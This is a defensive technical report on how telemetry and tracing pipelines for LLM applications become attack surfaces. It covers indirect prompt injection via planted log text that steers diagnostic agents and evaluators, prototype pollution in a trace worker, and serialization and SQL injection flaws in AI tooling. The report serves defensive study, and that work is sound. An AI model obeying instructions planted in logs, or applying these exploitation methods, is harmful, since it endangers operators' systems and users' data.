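# Observability and logging integrations as attack entry points for generative AI systems

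## What observability tools record and how a payload can act

Observability is the practice of working out what a running software system is doing from the records it produces, which engineers call telemetry. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) sorts telemetry into logs (text records of single events, such as an error), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load), and traces (records that follow one request through the parts of the system that handled it). A trace consists of steps called spans, which carry named values called span attributes. Observability tools collect telemetry, store it in searchable form, and raise alerts when something looks wrong.

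Teams that build on large language models rely heavily on traces because a model can give different answers to the same question, and a status code doesn't show why. So they record the text of the prompt, the answer, and the model's calls to outside tools. Langfuse, an open-source platform for this kind of tracing, reports more than 110 billion observations (individual recorded steps) a month.

Much of that text comes from outsiders. After the application has processed it, other programs parse it, store it, display it and sometimes pass it to another model. Any of these steps can go wrong on a string that did not harm the application itself. A payload is a string an attacker plants to make that happen.

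### One request, from the chat window to the dashboard

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chat assistant where a parcel is. The application sends the question to a model, which responds with a request to run a tool, in this case an order lookup. The application runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model writes a reply. A tracing library inside the application records each step as a span. Many such libraries follow OpenTelemetry, the open standard for producing and sending telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a span tree in which a top-level `invoke_agent` span contains one `chat` span for every model call and one `execute_tool` span for every tool the agent ran.

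Here is an invented trace for the parcel question, with the standard's attribute names and simplified values:

| Span | Span attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_0417 |
| `chat`, first call | `gen_ai.request.model` | example-model |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 412 |
| | `gen_ai.input.messages` | "Where is order 1182?" |
| | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | tool_calls |
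| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | lookup_order |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | order_id: 1182 |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | status: shipped; delivery note: "Leave with the neighbour at no. 9" |
| `chat`, second call | `gen_ai.output.messages` | "Your parcel is on its way and the driver will try no. 9." |

The customer typed the question just now. The customer also wrote the delivery note, but it may be weeks old and came in through a checkout form unrelated to the chat.

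The library sends finished spans in the background to an ingestion endpoint, the web address where the platform receives telemetry, along with an ingestion key that identifies the project. The next steps vary between products, but Langfuse has published its own in detail. According to Langfuse's *From Zero to Scale* (2024), the endpoint checks only the sender's authentication and the format of the request body, and a second container does the heavy processing later. In the current design, as Langfuse documents it, the web server writes the raw events to file storage and puts a reference to them in a queue. A background process, the worker, takes the reference from the queue, fetches and processes the events, and writes them to an analytics database called ClickHouse, which supplies the dashboard's data.

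This arrangement keeps a burst of traffic from overwhelming the database. It also means that a success response from the endpoint shows only that the key was valid and the body had the right shape, because no component has yet interpreted the contents.

The worker interprets the names of fields as well as their values, so both are input to the program. OpenTelemetry attributes often arrive with flat, dotted names such as `gen_ai.prompt.0.role`, which stands for the role field of the first prompt in a conversation. The worker has to expand these names into nested objects before the interface can draw a chat history. *Traces of RCE* (Silaghi, 2026) describes this expansion step and a flaw in it that let a crafted attribute name lead to code execution. The worker also has to match up the different names that libraries use for the same thing. For example, four separate attributes can each supply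 the "input" of a Langfuse observation.

Langfuse can show recorded outputs on a dashboard, and its worker can also send them to an outside model for scoring, which the company calls "LLM-as-a-Judge". A team can therefore have a second model processing its users' text without having set up anything it would consider an agent.

### Message content and the defaults

Ordinary monitoring already records some text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of an error about an unknown product ID, where the log line includes the request's stated origin, a header that the visitor's software fills in. Such text is usually short, whereas an AI trace can hold whole conversations, the system's hidden instructions, tool definitions, the arguments the model passed to the tools and everything the tools returned. The trace gives an attacker far more room and keeps natural language intact,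 which matters when a model reads it.

Whether a given trace holds all this depends on a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes message content, tool arguments and tool results as opt-in, and tells the writers of tracing libraries that they "SHOULD NOT capture" instructions, user messages and model outputs by default. The stated reasons are that the content is sensitive and often large, which raises storage costs, regulatory duties and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Developers then choose between three patterns:

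- record no content, which is the default;
- record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to places where volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or the storage complies with them, such as pre-production environments;
- keep the content in separate storage and put only references on the spans, which it recommends for production where volume or sensitivity is a concern.

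These conventions are not final. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, found in August 2026 that they still had "Development" status and that content capture was still opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only points to a separate repository, where the project has moved them.

OpenTelemetry's reasons concern storage costs, regulations and who may see the text. They don't address what the text may do to a person or model that reads it. Leaving content unrecorded helps with both privacy and protection from planted text, since the content can neither leak nor attack a later reader. The third pattern, separate storage with its own access list, keeps colleagues who aren't on the list from reading customers' messages, but workers and models on the list are still exposed to any text planted in them.

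Libraries also depart from the recommendation. OpenLLMetry, a widely known tracing library built on OpenTelemetry, writes prompts, completions and embeddings to span attributes by default, according to Traceloop's *Prompts, Completions and Embeddings*. Developers can stop this by setting `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false. According to Langfuse's *Why are trace input and output empty?*, the decorator in its Python library, a one-line marker placed above a function, captures the function's arguments and return value unless someone turns that off. Arize AI's OpenInference conventions include settings that replace hidden content with a fixed placeholder, but the setting that hides the text behind embeddings is off by default. By contrast, the Copilot assistant in VS Code follows the recommendation and exports only data such as model names, token counts and durations until a developer enables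 content capture.

Knowing that a team uses OpenTelemetry is therefore not enough to tell what it records. The team can check quickly by sending a harmless message that contains an unusual word and searching the stored spans for it.

### Log injection and Log4Shell

Attacks through log entries are much older than language models. The security foundation OWASP, in its archived *Log Injection* page, defines log injection as writing unvalidated user input to a log so as to forge entries or insert malicious content. The simplest form needs only a line break. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the example of a login form that logs the username from every failed login. An attacker submits a username that contains a line break followed by text formatted like a genuine warning. The log then shows two failed logins, the second for an administrator who never tried to log in. A variant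 makes failed attempts look successful, which can hide an intruder or frame someone else.

OpenSSF's remedy is to accept only usernames made from a short list of permitted characters and to escape line breaks in everything the application logs, so that each event stays on one line. OpenSSF also prefers structured logs, in which each entry is a data object with labelled fields, to free text.

What a payload can do also depends on how the log is displayed. GitHub's *Log Injection*, the documentation for one of its code-scanning rules, distinguishes plain-text logs, where an attacker can forge entries by inserting line breaks, from logs displayed as HTML, where an attacker can insert markup.

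Log4Shell showed that the damage could go well beyond a misleading record. Log4j, a very common Java logging library, looked for special expressions in the messages it logged and resolved them. In versions up to 2.14.1, an expression could direct Log4j to a server the attacker chose, so a single crafted request could run the attacker's code. *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, issued by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with partners in five countries, dates the disclosure to 10 December 2021. Carnegie Mellon University stressed at the time that the request could pass through several unaffected servers before reaching the vulnerable machine.

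### Prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. Pasquini and colleagues define it as an attack in which someone who controls part of a model's input tries to replace the model's task with another. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows an outsider's instructions contained in something it reads as data, such as a web page or a database record.

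Telemetry is data of this sort, and logging can turn a direct injection into an indirect one. If the shop's customer types a hostile instruction into the chat, that is a direct injection against the shop assistant, which may well refuse. The trace records the instruction word for word. When a second model reads the trace the next morning to find out why refusals went up, the same instruction becomes an indirect injection against a system with quite different tools.

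Defences against log injection do little to stop this kind of attack. Pasquini and colleagues point out that their planted text leaves the log format intact, so rules that enforce the format don't detect it. Escaping line breaks prevents an attacker from forging a log entry, but it doesn't block a planted English sentence, which works without a line break.

Models increasingly reach telemetry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes servers, which expose data, and clients, which are the AI applications that connect to them. If a monitoring platform runs an MCP server, a coding agent can fetch last night's errors itself, instead of relying on an engineer to read them on a screen and copy the relevant lines across. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026)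 reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

### The stages at which recorded text can do harm

A planted string can act when a program parses it, when it influences where telemetry goes, when a person views it, or when a model reads it or trains on it. The data an attacker must be able to write varies considerably between these stages.

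To attack the parser, an attacker has to supply input that it treats as structure or as a command, often attribute names or the shape of whole spans. The application's own code sets these, so a chat user rarely controls them and the attacker typically needs an ingestion key, though some monitoring products issue keys that are public by design. This barrier can fail, as it did in Log4Shell, where an ordinary logged value was enough. A successful attack could gain more here than at any other stage, because a worker has to hold connections to the platform's storage. In Langfuse, that storage includes the database of users, projects and API keys. Code that runs inside the worker can use those connections, and on a shared platform it may reach other customers' traces. A failed attempt can still crash the process and leave a gap in the records.

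Routing is a narrower problem that many deployments will not have. It arises when software takes the destination or credentials for its telemetry from caller-supplied input, such as a request header or an optional field in the request body. An attacker who controls that input may be able to send copies of traces, including prompts and tool results, to their own server, or make the application send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. Standard trace headers give callers less influence. If an application trusts these headers on requests from the internet, the caller can choose the trace identifier and, in common configurations, whether the request is traced.

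At the display stage, the payload can sit in an ordinary value, most obviously the text of a chat message, but the attack depends on a viewer that treats the value as markup. Chat-style trace viewers deserve close examination because they format raw attributes to make them easier to read, and each formatting feature adds code that interprets an outsider's text. A script that gets through runs in the browser of a logged-in engineer and can do what that engineer can do on the platform, which may include reading other traces or creating keys. Even without a script, markup may forge entries or load an image from the attacker's server, which tells the attacker that someone has opened the record.

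A model is the easiest target because the attacker needs only plain sentences in a recorded field that ends up in its input, with no key or special characters. What the attacker gains depends almost entirely on what the model can do afterwards. An evaluator that only returns scores can be made to return wrong ones, which hides bad outputs or buries good ones. An agent that diagnoses faults may have access to a command line, and Pasquini and colleagues used planted log text to steer such agents towards harmful repairs. Some teams have a person carry out the repair instead. This adds a check, but the person has to judge a recommendation based on evidence partly written by the attacker.

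A payload acts more slowly through training. Teams reuse traces as examples for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and an attacker whose text is selected can affect how the next version behaves. The attacker needs many accepted conversations, or a few with unusual weight in training, and usually cannot see whether any were included. The delay is awkward for the defender because deleting the original trace does not change a model that has already learned from it.

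## Finding which recorded fields outsiders can write

A tainted field is a part of a telemetry record that an outsider can write or influence. In a chatbot's trace, the customer's message is an obvious example. The same conversation may also leave tainted fields that are easier to overlook, such as a mistyped order number in an error message and a browser description in the web server's log. A team needs to know about all of them before it decides what to mask and which readers should lose access.

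### Building the inventory

The inventory consists of four lists, which a team can draft from configuration files and source code before it sends any test traffic.

A list of telemetry sources includes the tracing library, the application's own logs, the web server's access and error logs, metrics, and any error reporting that runs in the customer's browser. The same text can appear in several of them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for exceptions* describes a gradual move of exceptions (the error objects a program raises when an operation fails) from traces to logs, with a setting that sends them to both. A team that masks error text only in its traces may therefore still have it unmasked in its logs.

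The team should also list every credential that can write telemetry and where each one is kept. If an ingestion key ships inside a web page or mobile app, the team should treat every field in the project it writes to as tainted, because anyone with the key can fill in almost any part of a record. A later section covers exposed keys for Sentry and Datadog, two commercial monitoring products.

Listing the fields copied from requests takes longer, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* already identifies several. It requires the span for an incoming web request to include the URL path, and the query string if there is one. The span should normally include the User-Agent header too, in which the visitor's software describes itself. The client's address may come from the `X-Forwarded-For` header and the server's from `X-Forwarded-Host` or `Host`, though both addresses look like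 values the server worked out itself. A caller can write all three headers unless a proxy in between overwrites them. Libraries should record other headers only when a team names them.

Finally, the team lists every person, program and model that reads the records. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends that developers prevent untrusted data in a log entry from executing as code in the viewer, and let only authorised people read logs. The team can do neither without knowing who reads the logs and which viewers they use. The list should include alert emails, chat notifications, exports to a data warehouse, evaluators, and any coding agent that a developer has connected to the monitoring platform through MCP. The coding agent's connection may exist only on the developer's laptop.

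### Why errors are the usual way in

An outsider normally can't change the logging code or edit old records. Pasquini and colleagues therefore set two conditions for planting text. The outsider's action must make the system write a record, and the record must contain something the outsider supplied. Errors tend to meet both conditions, because engineers log them to find out what went wrong, and the input that caused the failure is often the best clue. For example, a burst of requests for missing pages leaves the requested URLs and User-Agent headers in the log, and a failed login leaves the user name.

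When Pasquini and colleagues requested a nonexistent page from SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, the web server logged an error containing the requested path twice and the Referer header, which names the page a visitor came from. The error also included the client's IP address, which an outsider can influence only within the range of valid addresses. When they tried to follow a nonexistent user, the application logged a warning that quoted the invented user name.

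When a generative AI system has content capture switched on, its traces store the conversation whether or not anything fails, so an attacker doesn't have to cause an error to get text recorded. An error can still help, because engineers and diagnostic agents tend to look at failed requests first.

### Common tainted fields and their limits

| Field | How an outsider can write to it | What limits or distorts the text |
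|---|---|---|
| URL path and query | Request any address on the site | URL encoding replaces spaces and many symbols, though some logs hold a decoded copy |
| User-Agent | Set the header | Little; OpenTelemetry's attribute holds the value as sent |
| Referer | Set the header | Common in web server logs, but on OpenTelemetry spans only by choice |
| User name | Fill in a login or sign-up form | The application's own validation |
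| Exception message | Supply input that the code quotes when it fails | The developer's fixed wording around the input |
| Prompt | Type in the chat | Length limits, and whether the team records content |
| Tool output | Write to whatever the tool reads | The tool's format, and whether the team records content |
| Span name | Usually impossible without an ingestion key | Libraries build it from templates and fixed names |
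| Attribute key | Usually impossible without an ingestion key | Application code sets it, with some exceptions |

URL encoding, which writes a space as `%20`, gives some accidental protection. In HotelReservation, another test application Pasquini and colleagues used, outsiders could taint only the traces that recorded request URLs. The encoding garbled the planted text, and agents sometimes ignored it, but most attacks on that application still succeeded. An attacker can also avoid the garbled spaces by joining words with underscores, which URL encoding leaves unchanged.

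Which copy of the URL a reader gets also matters. Henson, in *literal newlines logged in error log*, reported in 2012 that nginx, a widely used web server, wrote the same path in two forms on one error line. The quoted request kept its encoding, but nginx decoded the path in the file name, which turned encoded line breaks into real ones. An English sentence in the path would also be readable in the file name. Dounin (2020), in *any way to escape logged bytes?*, confirmed that nginx wrote error logs without escaping, and Henson's ticket is marked as an accepted defect.

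In the access log, however, which lists all requests, nginx by default replaces quotation marks, backslashes, control characters and non-ASCII characters with codes, according to documentation that Zhuravlev (2020) added. This breaks up Russian or Chinese text but leaves a plain English sentence in the User-Agent header almost unchanged.

Span names are much safer. OpenTelemetry builds the name of a web request's span from the method and a route template such as `/users/:userID`, and forbids libraries from using the raw path by default. This rule is meant to keep the number of different names small, and a team's own code can override it. A request with an invented method is named `HTTP`, but the outsider's text is still recorded in a separate attribute, `http.request.method_original`.

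OpenTelemetry names AI spans by combining the type of operation with the name of the model or tool. An outsider can influence these names if the application lets callers choose the model or loads tools from someone else's MCP server. Such a server also supplies the tools' descriptions, which the conventions recommend recording whenever they are available. Free text from a tool's supplier can therefore enter the traces even if the team has switched off content capture.

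Outsiders can control attribute keys when code turns names they supply into field names, for example by storing every form field or header under its own name. An August 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes such a flaw in the logging package `@logtape/syslog`. The package didn't validate the names of structured fields or escape line breaks in their values, so an outsider could inject log text through either. The flaw affected only deployments that had turned on a non-default option.

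The text in several of these fields is also recorded elsewhere. OpenTelemetry records a tool's result on the tool's span and again in the input to the next model call, which includes the chat history. The exception message often reappears at the top of the stack trace, the list of code locations that led to the error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for exceptions in logs* puts the message and the stack trace in separate attributes, so a filter has to cover both.

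### Canary tracing

After reading code and standards to predict which fields are tainted, a team can test the prediction by sending a canary, a unique harmless string, through the application and checking which fields it appears in. Pasquini and colleagues use this as the setup step of AIOpsShield, their defence for agents that read telemetry, and reuse the crawler and request generator from their attack tool, AIOpsDoom.

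1. Crawl the application. Their crawler records a browsing session, discards requests for static files such as images, and extracts each address that accepts input, together with its parameters. The team then adds any addresses it knows the crawler missed.
2. Send the canary in each field. The generator puts it into parameters, form data, cookies and headers, normally changing one field per request and leaving login tokens alone. It also adds new fields with the canary as both name and value, which tests for tainted keys, and requests pages that don't exist.
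3. Query every log, metric and trace that the observability tools hold, across all parts of the system.
4. Search the results for the canary and its variants, such as a different mix of capitals or a version in base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits.

Pasquini and colleagues found it hard to tell which request had produced which tainted record, because one request can leave several. Using a different canary for each field solves this. Canaries in the first run should contain only letters and digits, which URL encoding and nginx's escaping leave unchanged. A second run with spaces, quotation marks and accented letters then shows how each field distorts text. The Base64 form of a string depends on its position in the surrounding text, so it is safer to decode Base64 fields before searching them.

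The team should do all this in a test environment, because the generator causes errors on purpose and may set off alerts, and a chatbot under test may have tools that issue refunds or send emails. The search has to wait until the worker has caught up. If the system keeps only a sample of its traces, the team should turn sampling off for the run.

In one run against SocialNet, the attack tool sent 120 requests and left 29 tainted records, or about 24 per 100 requests. Pasquini and colleagues counted the tainted records by examining the application afterwards, which a real attacker could not have done. Across their main experiments, the average was about 75 tainted records per 100 requests for SocialNet, 22 for HotelReservation and 5.5 for an online shop. Because the rate varies so much, even within one application, the SocialNet count is a poor guide to how many tainted records another system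 would produce.

### A worked table for a customer-service chatbot

In this version of the parcel example, the shop that runs the assistant records message content. Engineers use a dashboard to read everything recorded. An evaluator reads finished conversations and can only return scores. The shop also runs a telemetry-reading agent, an AI model with tools that diagnoses faults. It reads the error logs and any span marked as failed, and it can restart services and roll back releases.

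In this invented table, a field's priority depends on how freely an outsider can write to it and on what its most powerful reader can do.

| Recorded field | Who can write to it | Who or what reads it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path and Referer in the web server's error log | Anyone on the internet | Engineers, agent | High |
| Order number quoted in an exception message | Anyone who opens the chat | Engineers, agent | High |
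| Chat history, including delivery notes from earlier lookups | Current and past customers | Engineers, evaluator; agent if a model call fails | Medium, or high if customers can make the call fail |
| User-Agent on the web request's span | Anyone on the internet | Engineers; agent if the server fails | Medium |
| Courier's status text in a tool result | The courier, and anyone who can write in its system | Engineers, evaluator | Medium |
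| Token count | Customers, but only as a number | Engineers | Low |
| Span name | The shop's developers | Engineers, agent | Low |
| Whole records sent with the ingestion key | Holders of the key, which stays on the shop's server | Worker, then all the readers above | Low, but high if the key leaks |

Two short error fields rank above the chat because they reach the agent directly, even though the chat gives an attacker by far the most room. The User-Agent row depends on how OpenTelemetry marks failures. It marks a server's span as failed only when the server itself fails, not when a visitor asks for a missing page, so this agent would not normally see the header after a simple bad request. If the shop let the agent read complete traces, the chat history, the User-Agent and the courier's text would all move to high.

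### What a canary run misses

As Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge, the result is only as complete as the crawl and the requests that follow it. A recorded browsing session can easily miss the mobile app's addresses, staff pages and the endpoints where partner companies send updates. A defender, unlike an attacker, can compare the crawler's list with the routes in the source code.

Their request generator also has two gaps, both easy to close by hand. It changes only the headers that the crawler's browser sent, which normally don't include `X-Forwarded-For`, the header that may supply the client's address. In structured data, it fills only the top-level fields, but many chat interfaces put the message text deeper, so the tool could leave the most obvious tainted field untested.

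Log statements that run only during rare errors, such as a payment provider timeout or a full database, are harder to check because odd input won't trigger them. A team can simulate the more likely failures while canaries are in use, and read the code of the remaining error handlers to see which variables they record.

Text that arrives through third-party tools never passes through the fields the generator fills. To test the delivery note, someone has to place an order with a canary in the note and later ask the chatbot about it. The same test works for a web page or shared document that the team can edit. If the team can't write to the source, as with the courier's live system, it should assume the field is tainted.

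A search for the canary can also miss fields that a model writes. If the assistant summarises a customer's complaint before passing it to a tool, the canary may disappear from the tool's arguments even though the customer determined their content. Finding no canary in a model-written field is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can't influence it, and the team should treat the field as tainted whenever the model's input included outsiders' text.

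## Securing the endpoint that receives traces

The shop in the last section gave a low priority to records sent with its ingestion key, because the key stays on its own server. If the key leaks, whoever holds it can choose attribute names as well as values. Silaghi describes how the security startup AISafe Labs found in April 2026 that one crafted attribute name could corrupt a Langfuse worker for every project it served. Langfuse has fixed the flaw. People without an ingestion key could exploit comparable parsing mistakes in LangChain and LiteLLM, two widely used tools for building on language models.

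### How one attribute name changed every object

To expand a dotted attribute name, a small function in Langfuse's worker splits it at the dots and works through the parts in order. For each part but the last, it looks inside the current object for something with that name, creates it if nothing is there, and steps into it. If the next part is a number, it creates a list instead of an object. At the last part it writes the value. An attribute called `gen_ai.prompt.0.role` with the value "user" therefore becomes:

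```
{ "gen_ai": { "prompt": [ { "role": "user" } ] } }
```

The function accepted any text as a part, including `__proto__`. An ordinary JavaScript object is linked to another object, its prototype, where JavaScript looks for any property the first object lacks. Accessing `__proto__` on an object gives its prototype, and nearly all plain objects in a process share the same one.

When a name had `__proto__` in the middle, the function followed it to the shared prototype and wrote the sender's value there. Every object in the process then appeared to have the new property, unless it already had its own property with that name. Programmers call this prototype pollution. It lasts until the process restarts, so a single request could affect everything the worker handled afterwards. The endpoint could still return its usual success response.

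The new property does nothing by itself, so an attacker has to find code that checks for an optional setting and behaves dangerously when that setting is present.

### Three attacks on the Langfuse worker

Silaghi demonstrated three attacks on test installations. Each required a valid ingestion key, which could belong to any project on the installation.

One attack exposed other projects' private traces. A sender can mark a trace as public, and the worker was supposed to treat the trace as private if it found no `public` property. Once the attacker had set `public` to `true` on the shared prototype, the worker read that value instead and stored the trace as public. Langfuse then returned the trace to callers who hadn't logged in. The attack worked on the default setup with one worker and no optional features. It affected traces that arrived after the pollution and didn't set `public` themselves.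 The test script already had the victim's project and trace identifiers, which a real attacker would have had to obtain.

Another attack ran the attacker's commands, but only where the team had configured Langfuse to publish its metrics to CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service. By default, the worker sends those metrics every 30 seconds through Amazon's software library, which first looks for credentials. One way to supply them is through a setting that names a program to print them. On a polluted worker, the library found the attacker's setting and ran the program it named. In the test, CloudWatch rejected the fake credentials, but the command had already run.

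The remaining attack also ran commands and didn't need CloudWatch, but the attacker had to be logged in as a member of a project. When someone mentions a colleague in a comment, the worker sends an email, and the attacker could pollute the email settings to make the mail library start a program of their choice. The attacker had to create many comments (80 by default in the test script), let the jobs get past the database and validation code, and pollute the worker while the jobs were waiting for a response from ClickHouse. Polluting the worker earlier didn't work because the extra properties tended to break that code.

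Silaghi ranks the CloudWatch attack as the most severe, but the exposure of private traces was probably the more pressing problem for most installations because it didn't require special configuration or lucky timing.

The protection from requiring a key depended on who could get one. On a company's private installation, an attacker would have to be an insider or steal a key. On a shared service with open registration, anyone can create a project and receive a key legitimately. An attacker might not have needed a key at all if an application copied outsiders' form fields or headers into attribute names, because the application could have sent the crafted name with its own valid key.

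### Versions, dates and the fix

AISafe Labs found the flaw in version 3.167.4 on 10 April 2026, reported it to Langfuse the next day and verified the fix on 16 April. Silaghi published the details on 7 May and advises users to upgrade to 3.168.0 or later. The write-up doesn't identify the first affected version, so teams should assume that any earlier release is vulnerable.

Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* page credits AISafe Labs and lists pull request 13201 as the fix. The entry has no CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners commonly use, though other entries on the page do. A scanner may therefore miss an old Langfuse installation, so checking the version directly is safer. The page also lists several flaws in Langfuse's outbound connections, which the next section covers.

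The fix has three levels:

- The function stops expanding a name if any part of it is `__proto__`, `constructor` or `prototype`.
- It steps only into properties that an object has itself, and ignores inherited ones.
- Code further along is to hold attacker-influenced data in objects that have no prototype. When Silaghi wrote, the audit of that code was still going on.

The list needs all three names because an attacker can also reach the shared prototype through `constructor` and then `prototype`. The JavaScript library for LangSmith, LangChain's tracing platform, blocked `__proto__` but left this other route open. According to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker could use it by controlling the keys in data that an application passed to `createAnonymizer()`, a function that removes sensitive text. A team could therefore have exposed itself to the attack by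 trying to protect its users' privacy. The function runs inside the application, so the attack required no ingestion key. Version 0.5.18 fixed the flaw. Corgea, a security company that republishes the advisory, dates the report to 24 March 2026 and the confirmed fix to 9 April, a day before AISafe Labs found the Langfuse flaw.

### How LangChain mistook model output for its own objects

To store an object or send it elsewhere, programs often serialise it, turning it into text or simple data, and later deserialise it to build the object again. LangChain marks its own serialised objects with a reserved key, `lc`. Until December 2025, its functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key. If that data was supplied by an outsider, `load()` and `loads()` treated it as a LangChain object and built it (CVE-2025-68664).

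An attacker's data could also arrive through the model's output. LangChain stores extra information about a model's answer in free-form fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, describes these fields as the most common attack route. An attacker uses prompt injection to put LangChain's reserved structure into one of the fields, which the application later serialises and deserialises.

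The advisory lists the logging method `astream_log()` and version 1 of the event-streaming method `astream_events()` as affected, since both use the faulty serialisation internally. Version 2 of `astream_events()` isn't vulnerable. The advisory also lists two features that process previously recorded runs: an evaluator class, if a team applies it to untrusted runs, and a loader that reads chat messages from LangSmith. With these two features, planted data could remain in a stored trace until a team scored or reused that trace.

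By default, `load()` replaced a certain kind of marked structure with the value of an environment variable, where many applications keep passwords and API keys. If the application then put the rebuilt data into a conversation, the attacker could read the secret there. Cyata (2025), whose researcher found the flaw, also describes a way to steal secrets without seeing any reply. LangChain's default list of permitted classes included one for Amazon's Bedrock service that made a web request as soon as a program created it. The attacker could choose the request's address and have a secret placed in one of its headers.

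Cyata did not find a way to execute code through `loads()` alone. An attacker could execute code if the application then rendered a Jinja2 prompt template the attacker had supplied, because Jinja2 templates can run Python. Cyata reports no attacks on real systems.

NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions of `langchain-core` as those before 0.3.81, and those from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A team may have installed this package only as a dependency of something else. The JavaScript edition had the same weakness (CVE-2025-68665), and OSV lists `@langchain/core` 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 among the fixed versions.

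LangChain now wraps ordinary dictionaries that contain `lc` so that the loader can distinguish them from real objects. By default, `load()` now builds only approved classes from the core package, does not read environment variables and blocks Jinja2 templates.

Langfuse and LangChain had much the same flaw. Each gave a name special meaning but accepted that name in data from outsiders. The LangChain flaw is easier to exploit because a chat message can be enough.

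### Failed requests and trace headers as input

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives an organisation one address for many model providers and records who uses which model. It stores the keys it issues as hashes, which are scrambled values that are hard to turn back into the keys. A proper key starts with `sk-`. If a caller sent a value without that prefix, LiteLLM refused the request and recorded the failure.

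LiteLLM version 1.81.16 added a helper that tried to include details about the key in that record. Bishop Fox's *CVE-2026-42208* explains that the helper looked up the rejected key in the database without hashing it, and that the lookup code pasted the key directly into the query text. This permitted SQL injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command, so a caller whom LiteLLM had just rejected could run commands in its database. The caller still received the normal "unauthorized" response, but could extract data bit by bit by measuring how long the response took.

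OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) lists 1.83.7 as the first fixed version. That version passes the key to the query as a separate parameter, which the database never treats as a command. For teams that can't upgrade at once, the advisory suggests turning off error logs, but Bishop Fox found in the source code that this closes only one of two routes to the vulnerable query. LiteLLM relied on assertions to reject malformed keys, and some installations run Python in a mode that skips assertions. On those installations, a malformed key would reach the query even with error logs off, though Bishop Fox did not test this route.

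The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the LiteLLM vulnerability 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's database on 24 April 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. The attempts targeted the tables that hold API keys, provider credentials and configuration. Sysdig saw no later use of any stolen credentials and did not confirm a compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Update* recommends upgrading to version 1.83.10 and reviewing the database's query history if untrusted networks could reach an affected gateway.

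Attackers can also exploit headers that link traces across services. `TracingMiddleware`, a component of LangSmith's Python library, reads these headers from incoming requests so that a trace can continue from one server to the next. Docker Scout's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* describes how the middleware merged a header field into the new record without validating it. A caller could use the field to add an attachment and name a file on the server as its source. A check should have prevented the server from opening the file, but it never took effect because it tested for a different data type from the one that arrived. The tracing thread then uploaded the file to LangSmith.

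The caller could not redirect the upload, so only someone with access to the team's LangSmith workspace could read the file. That still matters where contractors or junior staff can view traces but not access the servers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59152 langsmith* (2026) record dates from July and lists 0.8.18 as the fixed version.

### Checking names, types and sizes

A complete blocklist of dangerous names would have stopped all three attacks on Langfuse, but LangSmith's incomplete list shows the weakness of relying on one. A program can avoid most of the problem by expanding attributes into a JavaScript `Map` or an object without a prototype, where `__proto__` is an ordinary key. It should still keep the blocklist, because other code may later copy the data into ordinary objects.

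A schema, which defines the fields a record may have and their types, gives broader protection if it is applied at the right point. In the Langfuse case, the check has to cover the flat names before the worker expands them. Checking the finished object would have found nothing odd, because the harmful value was on the prototype. For LangSmith, a list of the fields that a header may set would have kept attachments out. LangSmith's ineffective check is also a reason to test each guard with data in the form that the running system passes to it.

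A strict schema is awkward for AI traces because the naming conventions are still changing. Langfuse accepts additional attributes that are popular with other libraries, according to its *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* page. One workable compromise is to expand only the attributes the interface needs to display a conversation and store the rest flat, exactly as received. Engineers can still search the flat attributes, though these are less convenient to read.

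A key or user name can satisfy a schema and still contain SQL, so database queries need to take every recorded value as a separate parameter. This would have stopped the LiteLLM attack on both routes.

Limits on size and depth protect against records that exhaust the worker's memory or keep it busy for minutes. They would not have stopped any of these attacks, which all fit into small, shallow records. According to NewReleases' *github PostHog/posthog-js posthog-js@1.418.8* (2026), the JavaScript library of the analytics platform PostHog has, since August 2026, limited the attributes of logs and metrics to 10,000 values overall, with at most 1,000 entries in any one object and no nesting deeper than 20 levels. It marks whatever it cuts off as truncated. A team could start from these figures and adjust them to fit its longest legitimate conversations.

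PostHog applies its limits in the sender's library, but an attacker with a key can skip the library and write directly to the endpoint, so the platform has to enforce its own limits. If the worker turns numbers in names into list positions, it should limit those numbers too, because otherwise a short name can produce a list with millions of empty places.

### Reading stored traces as plain data

A program that displays, counts or scores old traces rarely needs to rebuild the original objects. It can read the stored text as ordinary JSON and extract the fields it needs, such as the role and content of each message. A team that had done this would not have been exposed to the LangChain flaw through its stored traces. Teams that used LangChain's streaming functions still needed to upgrade, because those functions serialised and rebuilt objects internally.

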